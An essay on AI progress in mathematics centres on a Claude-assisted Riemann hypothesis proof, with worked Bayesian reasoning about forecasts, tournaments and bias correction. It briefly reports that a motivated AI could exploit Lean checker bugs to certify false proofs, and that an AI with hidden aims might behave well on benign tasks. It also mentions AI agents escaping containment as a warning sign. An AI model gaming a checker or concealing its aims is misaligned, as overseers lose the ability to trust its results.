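An Olympiad contestant spends about an hour and a half on each problem, while serious research takes months or years. In March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write research papers in number theory as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, was publishing in 2025. Under the terms set out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the models would have to work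 without detailed guidance and on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper, and Litt would be the judge.

Litt offered Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, staking $750 against $250, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Such a bet is fair to someone who gives AI a 25 per cent chance of success, since 0.25 × $750 equals 0.75 × $250. Litt's probability was therefore presumably below 25 per cent and Besiroglu's above it, but we can't tell from the odds how far. Deciding how much epistemic credit each deserves would require their actual probabilities, which Litt and Besiroglu, unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky, had not published.

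The terms also left some room for judgement. Litt told traders the bet was about a repeatable ability, as a stand-in for whether AI could outdo top mathematicians at research, but one extraordinary result, such as an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would still be enough. He thought models might write great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others, and meant to favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

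After the Olympiad, Litt called the gold immensely impressive but thought it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the obstacles to independent research by AI. He acknowledged that AI might already have overcome some of them, and advised against reading too much into recent progress.

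By February 2026 he expected to lose. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he describes slowly revising his timelines over the preceding year, rather than in response to any single event. Moving from at most 25 per cent to more than 50 requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 3. Several modest pieces of evidence can together reach that ratio. The Olympiad gold may have been one of them, though Litt's advice in July suggests that he gave it little weight.

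Litt conceded in early August 2026, after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. Zvi Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Litt called the results "a big deal". Another researcher worked on the same ten problems with Fable, a model already available, and solved five of them within about a day. As with the Olympiad, part of the news was that existing systems could do more than anyone had tried to do with them.

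Litt conceded the wager before any AI had met its terms. He told Be Giant that he expected one to do so very soon, and the bet still had three and a half years to run. Besiroglu had once been in the same position. In April 2022, he and Matthew Barnett offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet against people who expected dangerously powerful AI within a few years. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year.

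Litt gave two main reasons for changing his mind. He had thought that the models lacked certain abilities that mathematicians need. Some of these were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could make up for them with their enormous knowledge and other superhuman strengths.

He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now considers definitely false. He thinks the high-quality work that models were doing in August 2026 was a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. Anyone who had planned to treat an AI-written *Annals* paper as proof that AI matched top mathematicians in all their work should therefore expect the paper earlier and conclude less from it.

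## The Riemann hypothesis and the reply that the problem was easier than expected

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several independent checking programs had accepted the proof by the next day.

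### Forecasts before the proof

Hardly anyone had expected a solution so soon. A few days earlier, the median Metaculus forecast was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many Metaculus forecasters do not keep their entries up to date. The real estimate was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. In September AI had solved Navier–Stokes, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and forecasts entered the previous year could not reflect that. Part of the gap between 2035 and 2026 was therefore due to news that people following AI already knew.

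A median date also gives little information about the near future. If the median date for a proof is nine years away, and the chance of finding it is the same each day until it is found, then the chance of a proof is 7 per cent in the first year and about 0.8 per cent in the first 40 days.

Other forecasts were no closer. In the autumn Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Their figure for Riemann alone cannot have been higher, and was probably much lower. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026) recalls a consensus in September that Riemann would be far harder than Navier–Stokes.

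Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers any Millennium problem, and requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. By early 2025, its 14 forecasters had made a bolder prediction, with a median date of December 2033 and a 39 per cent chance of a date before 2030.

Claude's own forecast was poor. Asked about a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Assuming a constant rate, the Metaculus median implies a probability about 17 times as high. When Claude reviewed the forecast afterwards, it said its biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless something has happened. If such a question is 100 times as likely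 when a proof already exists as when none does, a probability of 0.05 per cent becomes almost 5 per cent. Mowshowitz says Claude made several other mistakes and had done nothing to justify such confidence.

There had been warnings that a proof might be near. In August Anthropic described an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis, which failed but produced a new partial result. The hypothesis says that certain numbers, the zeros of a function Riemann studied, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known only that each zero was less than 1/2 away from the line, and by October AI had proved that the distance was at most 3/8. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. When someone at a dinner the evening before Alpöge's announcement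 asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, Aaronson replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

### Explaining away

Some people responded to the proof by saying that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. This reply appeals to explaining away. For example, a wet lawn raises the probability that it rained, but finding that the sprinkler was on lowers it again.

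Imagine a forecaster who, before the proof, gave a 20 per cent chance to fast AI progress and a 20 per cent chance to the Riemann hypothesis being an easy problem, meaning much easier than its reputation. The forecaster regarded these as independent. The proof could arrive by late 2026 in any of four situations:

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of the proof | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
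| Slow progress, hard problem | 64% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Fast progress, hard problem | 16% | 20% | 3.20% |
| Slow progress, easy problem | 16% | 20% | 3.20% |
| Fast progress, easy problem | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.04% |

Once the proof arrives, the probability of fast progress is (3.20 + 2.00) / 9.04, or about 58 per cent. The probability that the problem was easy is the same, because the two causes have the same numbers in the table.

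If the forecaster then learns for certain that the problem was easy, only the two rows with an easy problem remain, and the probability of fast progress falls to 2.00 / 5.20, or about 38 per cent. The reply removes about half of the update. The rest remains because even an easy problem was more likely to be solved by 2026 if progress was fast, by a ratio of 50 to 20. If the forecaster had instead learned that the problem was as hard as its reputation suggested, the probability of fast progress would have risen to 83 per cent.

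For the reply to cancel the update completely, the forecaster must know that the problem was easy, and must also believe that

P(proof | fast progress, easy problem) = P(proof | slow progress, easy problem)

If an easy problem had a 50 per cent chance of being solved at either speed, for example, learning that it was easy would bring the probability of fast progress back to 20 per cent. This assumes, like the table, that ease and fast progress are initially independent. It is hard to believe that the Riemann hypothesis had the same chance at both speeds, because it was exactly as easy in 2020 as in 2026, and the AI of 2020 could make no progress on it. Its easiness may explain why solving it did not take even better AI, but something still had to improve first.

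People who make this reply usually infer that the problem was easy from the fact that AI solved it early. In the table, the early solution already raises the probability that the problem was easy from 20 to 58 per cent, and the probability of fast progress is also 58 per cent. To lower the probability of fast progress further, the forecaster needs separate evidence that the problem was easy.

The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language, which does not suggest an easy problem, but Alpöge expects other people to simplify it enormously. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a shortened proof dated 25 November, five days after the original. A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, also has a 940-page draft of a different proof, which he says is far from ready. If Masullo's approach works, one person could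 have solved the problem without AI.

A forecaster might consider quick simplification of the proof three times as likely for an easy problem as for a hard one. Observing it would then raise the probability that the problem was easy from 58 to 80 per cent and lower the probability of fast progress from 58 to 47 per cent. A ratio of three may be too high, since a proof can be short and still be very hard to find.

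The 20 per cent prior for an easy problem is also generous, because mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. With a prior of 5 per cent and the same chances of a proof, the probability of fast progress would rise to 73 per cent instead of 58. Stronger prior evidence that the problem is hard makes it less likely that the proof came from the problem being easy.

On the first day, a mistake in the checking was a third possible explanation. Aaronson pointed out that bugs in Lean had in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. In that case AI would not have reached the milestone, and there would have been no reason to update. Aaronson still bet on the proof, partly because nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.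 Other checks soon left this explanation with almost no probability. Rubinstein's copy of the proof passed all four of his checks, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists acceptances by checkers that different people had written independently. Two of the programs used by the Lean and Mathlib communities come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

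### What else might be easier than expected

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, granted that the problem might have been easy and asked what else people had misjudged. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his answer that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be too.

Soares denies that the ease of the problem is a fact about number theory alone. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20 per cent chance that much better AI algorithms are easy to find. If they are, people may overrate the difficulty of intellectual problems generally, so the forecaster gives the Riemann hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being easy. If they aren't, that chance is 12.5 per cent. Weighted by the probability of each case, these figures average to the original 20 per cent chance that the Riemann hypothesis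 is easy.

The proof then raises the probability that better algorithms are easy to find from 20 to 34 per cent, because it makes it more likely that the problem was easy. Learning for certain that the problem was easy raises that probability further, to 50 per cent, but lowers the probability of fast progress from 58 to 38 per cent. Anyone who is reassured about AI by the reply has to weigh this drop against the higher probability that better algorithms are easy to find, since such algorithms would themselves speed up progress.

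The size of this effect depends on how strongly the two kinds of difficulty are linked. There is some reason to expect a link, because people judge both largely by how long human experts have struggled, and the proof suggests that this is a poor guide to how long machines will need. But someone who thinks mathematics is a special case can assume there is no link, in which case Soares's point adds nothing.

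### A warning named in advance

AI had been solving well-known mathematical problems all year, and in October OpenAI released about 700 results at once. An observer could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI had solved were just the ones that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other result in mathematics, as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

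Naming a problem beforehand matters because it fixes how many chances there were for a surprise. In the table above, the proof has a 26 per cent chance if progress is fast and a 4.8 per cent chance if it is slow, a likelihood ratio of 5.4. If there were a hundred famous problems with the same chances, each independent of the others once the speed of progress is known, the chance of at least one being solved would be 99.3 per cent even under slow progress. An observer who waits to see which one is solved therefore learns almost nothing about the speed of progress.

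| What the forecaster hears | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Probability of fast progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one problem named in advance has fallen | 26% | 4.8% | 58% |
| At least one of ten named problems has fallen | 95% | 39% | 38% |
| At least one of a hundred famous problems has fallen | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 20% |

Selection also makes the "easy problem" reply more plausible. If AI tries everything, its first successes will mostly be the problems that are easiest for it. A problem that people chose years earlier for its reputation has no more than the ordinary chance of being easy. (An observer who knew how many of the hundred problems had fallen, rather than just that one had, could learn a great deal from the total.)

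There is good evidence that several people had firmly named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. In 2024 Sutherland, who later helped to check the proof, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Yudkowsky called a solution a dangerous threshold. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove the hypothesis. This is weaker evidence, because Bostrom's story is about a badly chosen goal.

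People can remember advance warnings that nobody gave. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, then found that it was about P versus NP, a different famous problem. Häggström acknowledges this in his post and thinks Alexander's argument works equally well for the Riemann hypothesis. But the difference matters to a forecaster who wants to limit selection effects, because if either problem would have counted, there were two chances of a hit.

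Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls other warning signs. Twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists would have said that they would panic only after AI agents had broken out of containment or conspired to hack websites, and AI had solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. Aaronson was writing in September, before the Riemann proof, and thought that these signs had already appeared. Each sign is a little less special because it is one of several, but a forecaster can still use the list fairly by counting the signs that have not appeared as well as those that have.

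An advance warning also makes it harder to change the standard afterwards, but it does not show that the people who gave it were right. Those who named the Riemann hypothesis presumably assumed that only a very general intelligence could prove it, and they could have been wrong.

### Short timelines and the risk of catastrophe

Häggström considers it likely that within months the best AI systems will be good enough at AI research to start a cycle of self-improvement, perhaps leading to superintelligence that humans cannot control. He argues that the ability to do AI research has much in common with mathematical ability, and also with software engineering and cybersecurity, the two other fields in which AI advanced enormously over the preceding year. He regards attempts to avoid this conclusion, including the "easy problem" reply, as mostly wishful thinking.

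Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the techniques behind the proof. He expects them to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. That is too weak for a bomb, but the same production line might be able to enrich it further.

Snider agrees that timelines are short but denies that the proof should raise anyone's probability of catastrophe. He considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely and independently in the world. He also argues that Claude's abilities grew enormously without its behaviour going wrong in the way some theorists had feared. It kept working on an extremely hard problem instead of declaring the task impossible or looking for someone else's solution. He thinks an AI like this might be able to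 do the research needed to make later systems safe.

The two claims are compatible, but a forecaster who accepts both has to change another number. Let the forecaster initially give a 40 per cent chance to AI automating AI research within two years, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does and 10 per cent if it takes longer. The total risk is

0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 10% = 18%

If the proof raises the chance of early automation to 70 per cent and nothing else changes, the total risk rises to 24 per cent. To keep the total at 18 per cent, the forecaster must lower the risk in the early case from 30 to about 21 per cent. That requires evidence that is about 1.6 times as likely if early automation goes well as if it ends in catastrophe.

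Claude's good conduct on one problem may not be very strong evidence that it is trustworthy. An AI with hidden aims would have had little reason to misbehave while working on number theory, so it would probably have done the job too. Snider also describes Claude as trustworthy enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks, but Alpöge says he steered the early stages. The order in which abilities arrived is better evidence for Snider's view, because it bears directly on whether AI can help with safety research before it becomes dangerous.

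A commenter on Snider's post replies that this depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If it is far harder, or impossible, AI may now be able to speed up its own development while still being far from able to make itself safe. Two people who agree about timelines could therefore update their probability of catastrophe in opposite directions.

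### The case against the step to AI research

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks the proof is amazing but denies that it shows much about other fields. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, first points out that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, worked with Claude for a long time, and chose the directions to explore. Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone.

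More importantly, Marcus argues that Alpöge and Claude depended on Mathlib as well as Lean. Mathlib is a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it, and few questions in those fields allow a formal check. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on such checks would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which many people thought would change the world, although Deep Blue turned out to be good at little besides chess.

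The pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic explains why the proof checker Lean matters so much. In mathematics, a machine can try any number of approaches, because Lean rejects every false proof and the machine can build on each small result that passes. Readers see only the ideas that worked. Empirical scientists, by contrast, need data, which they can never be perfectly confident in, and a shortage of proofs almost never holds back biology.

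A hypothetical system whose ideas are right one time in 10,000 would probably succeed within 10,000 tries if attempts were cheap and the checker were perfect. The same system, though no less intelligent, would be almost useless in a field where each test costs $1 million and wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad ideas. Ten thousand tests would cost $10 billion and approve about 100 bad ideas for every good one.

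Marcus and Neuroskeptic are writing mainly about other sciences and business, but a sceptic can extend their case to AI research, where experiments are expensive and Greenblatt had found AI poor at choosing between them. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one, and there is no equivalent of Lean for checking which research direction is worth a year's computing budget. On this view, proving the Riemann hypothesis and automating AI research have less in common than Häggström thinks, because the proof shows what AI can do under conditions that AI research seldom offers.

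A sceptic who thinks this can accept all the earlier arithmetic about fast progress and still barely move. Take two forecasters who both raise fast progress from 20 to 58 per cent after the proof:

| | Chance of automated AI research by 2030 if progress is fast | Chance if it is slow | Forecast before the proof | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in the link | 60% | 10% | 20% | 39% |
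| Sceptic | 15% | 10% | 11% | 13% |

Some of the sceptics' arguments are weaker than others. The need for human guidance is a poor reason to be relaxed about AI research, since AI companies employ many experts who can guide their systems in the same way. Neuroskeptic also reports that within days other AI agents had produced serious proofs with no human input. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, Claude is a general model that also writes software. Marcus would reply that the combination of Claude, Lean and Mathlib is specialised even if Claude isn't.

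The point about checking is much harder to answer. Yudkowsky accepts it with his phrase "anything you can definitely test", but claims that improving AI can be tested. Part of it certainly can, because a company can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. Williams allows that faster progress may follow, because solving the Riemann hypothesis looks similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models. But he also allows that we might live in a world where AI solves the hardest mathematics and struggles to plan a wedding. To tell which world we are in, forecasters need to know how much of AI research a company can test easily and reliably, which they cannot learn from a proof in number theory.

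Marcus adds that Anthropic's share price hardly moved in after-hours trading. This is some evidence about the company's profits, which a result in pure mathematics was unlikely to change much. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because investors may expect faster research without knowing which company will gain from it.

### The market on P versus NP

Traders in another market, by contrast, raised the price of a bet that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5 to over 50 per cent within about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson considers it the most important open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled.

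Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but also thinks the price should have been above 5 per cent to begin with. Bayes' rule allows a tenfold rise only if traders had given the Riemann proof a chance of 10 per cent or less. In the worked example, its chance was 9 per cent. A trader with that estimate could go from 5 to 50 per cent only if they had believed that about nine in ten of the futures in which someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 also contained a Riemann proof by November 2026. That belief is strange, because AI could easily have solved the two problems in the other order, or both during 2027.

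More ordinary beliefs lead to a smaller rise. If P versus NP can be solved before 2028 only under fast progress, a starting price of 5 per cent implies a 25 per cent chance in that case. When the probability of fast progress rises to 58 per cent, the price should rise to about 14 per cent. But after a summer and autumn of AI proofs, the starting price perhaps should have been 15 per cent, and the same reasoning then gives 43 per cent. Most of the jump could then have been a correction of an earlier mistake, and only a small part an overreaction. Few people may have looked at the market before the Riemann proof drew attention to it, and Mowshowitz hadn't known it existed.

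The prices for different dates were also hard to reconcile. With 37 days of 2026 left, the market price implied a 16 per cent chance that someone would resolve the problem by the end of the year. If the chance per day were constant, a price of 50 per cent for the whole period to the end of 2027 would imply only about a 6 per cent chance for those 37 days. Traders may have suspected that a company already had an unannounced proof, as Anthropic briefly did with the Riemann hypothesis. Patrick McKenzie, the writer who drew attention to the jump, had placed no bets, partly because he didn't think he heard better rumours than the buyers did.

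Mowshowitz considers 16 per cent possible but too high. He has no strong opinion on the price for 2028 and thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. The same traders may therefore have overreacted when pricing the next five weeks but underreacted when pricing the next nine years.

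## Learning from a run of surprises in the same direction

The Riemann proof was one of many AI results to arrive well before most forecasters expected. One disbelieved event may be bad luck, but several in the same direction suggest that the forecasters share a mistake. To measure that mistake, we need records that also include questions on which AI met or fell short of expectations.

### The 2022 tournament

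One such record is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Bridget Williams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and the members debated and forecast again.

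Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Rose Hadshar explains that for later dates the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could check the answers in time.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved:

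| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

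Forecasters were therefore not too pessimistic about technology in general. In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about the climate. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may come from a habit of expecting a lot of change in their own field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The same rule would have performed very poorly on the AI benchmarks.

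The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views about long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent and the experts' was 3 per cent. The record so far gives little reason to prefer either figure.

Faster AI progress would not close this gap by itself. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar reports, the superforecasters who replied gave a median risk of 0.225 per cent, or 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The experts who replied gave an unconditional median of 2 per cent. A superforecaster with the median views who became certain of AGI by 2070 should therefore more than quadruple their estimate, but it would still be half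 the experts' figure.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

More recent forecasts were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done pretty well by expecting whatever those leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

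Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted 23 per cent on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 per cent a year early. The results for his other three formal forecasts were still within the ranges he had given.

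Todd traces many of his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged low scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

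The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

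Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July. Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion, may prove too high.

### Forecasts that were about right

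Some groups saw the benchmark results coming. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
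| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. On FrontierMath, the median respondent expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. Some respondents had the advantage of forecasting after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent.

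These respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People who already expected fast progress had little to learn from these scores. Respondents who gave later dates for such machines predicted the year's results about as well as those who gave earlier dates, so we can't use the survey to judge whose timelines are better.

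An older Metaculus tournament shows why the choice of question matters. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and checked where each true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should fall above the 90th percentile about as often as below the 10th, and the same balance should hold across the rest of the range. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias.

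Prieto did find errors in a consistent direction within categories. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubts that every one of these measures is informative about AI, since the computing questions included supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence about forecasters today.

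The gap between benchmarks and other measures remains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the tasks AI was forecast to complete in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as those it completed at either company. Someone who judged progress by these data would have been surprised in the other direction.

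Before correcting for a bias, a forecaster should identify which forecasts it affects. There is good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, as well as its revenue. That evidence doesn't justify shifting every forecast about AI towards faster change, let alone every forecast about technology.

### Many misses with one cause

Suppose a forecaster thinks two trends are equally likely. AI will score 60 per cent on each of five benchmarks if the faster trend holds, and 30 per cent if the slower one does. A sensible forecast for each benchmark is 45 per cent, halfway between the two, which is where Todd's forecasts often fell. If the faster trend holds, all five forecasts will be 15 points too low, but all five misses will come from a single error about the trend.

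An observer who treats related surprises as independent will greatly overestimate the evidence that a forecaster is biased. Suppose four events happen, each of which a forecaster had given a 10 per cent chance. The observer compares the hypothesis that the forecaster is well calibrated with the hypothesis that the forecaster is biased and such events really happen 40 per cent of the time. If the events are independent, the likelihood ratio for bias is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. If they all depend on one cause, so that either all four happen or none does, the ratio is only 4.

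Real cases fall somewhere between. When errors are equally variable and every pair has the same correlation r, the average of n errors is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four errors are worth 1.6 independent errors, and a hundred are worth just under two.

How strongly the four AI results in the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether each group treated the results as independent. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would be right if each group had treated them as independent. If all four amounted to one result, the ratio would be about 3 to 1. MATH was also among the benchmarks in Jacob Steinhardt's earlier forecasting experiment, so adding that experiment as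 fresh evidence would count part of the same error twice.

A single mistake about the speed of progress affects every forecast that relied on it. A run of surprises caused by one such mistake is weaker evidence of incompetence than a run of unrelated surprises, but it is more useful for predicting what comes next.

### Estimating and correcting a shared bias

Suppose a forecaster dated five milestones, and they arrived zero, one, two, three and four years early. The average error is two years. It would be a mistake to move every other date forward by two years, because some of the error is probably luck. Each error can be split into parts:

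error = lasting bias + shock of the period + luck

The lasting bias is a flaw in the forecaster's method, such as a tendency to underrate exponential growth. The shock is a development that affected every milestone in this period, such as an unexpectedly good training method. Luck affects each milestone separately.

Before looking at the record, let the forecaster think that each part averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years for the bias, 1.5 for the shock and 2 for luck. If all three are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' rule divides the average error in proportion to the squares of these numbers. Because luck partly averages out over five milestones, its square is divided by five:

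estimated bias = 2 × 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.5² + 2²/5) = 2 × 2.25 / 5.3 ≈ 0.85 years

The estimate for the shock is also 0.85 years, which leaves 0.3 for luck.

The right correction depends on when the forecast was made. A forecast as old as the five that missed is affected by both the bias and the shock, so its date should move about 1.7 years earlier. A new forecast already takes the better training method into account and needs only the 0.85-year correction for bias. If the forecaster has also fixed the faulty forecasting method, as Todd says he did, a further correction would adjust for the same bias twice.

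More milestones from the same period would help only to a limited extent. Ten milestones, again two years early on average, would give an estimated bias of 0.92 years, and even a thousand would not raise it above one year, because the bias cannot be separated from a shock that affects all of them. Five milestones from this period and five from another with a different shock would give 1.19 years if both groups averaged two years early. A forecaster who has been too slow in several periods therefore has much better grounds for suspecting the method than one who has been too slow in only one.

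### Can a Bayesian predict the next update?

Anyone who finds a bias of this kind can predict that their uncorrected forecasts will keep moving the same way. In an essay written soon after GPT-4's release, Joe Carlsmith describes a version of this in people's fears about AI. A company releases a better model, and people who had not worried about catastrophe become much more worried, even if they had expected the model to be about that good. Carlsmith thinks they should have worried earlier.

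A Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of an update, as Carlsmith points out, although people sometimes take conservation of expected evidence to rule this out. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election should be 99 per cent sure that the newspaper will make them more confident. The small chance of a large fall in confidence balances the likely small rise, as the principle requires.

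His worked example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be "scary smart", and you would put the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Your probability today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. A person who can't yet picture the model may say 10 per cent, then jump to 50 when it arrives as expected, because they mistake its vividness for new evidence.

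Carlsmith found the same error in his own work. He had published a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. The two figures implied about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if such AI existed, so he should have expected to be about 92 per cent confident of survival when he encountered it. He realised that he would be much more frightened than this implied, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

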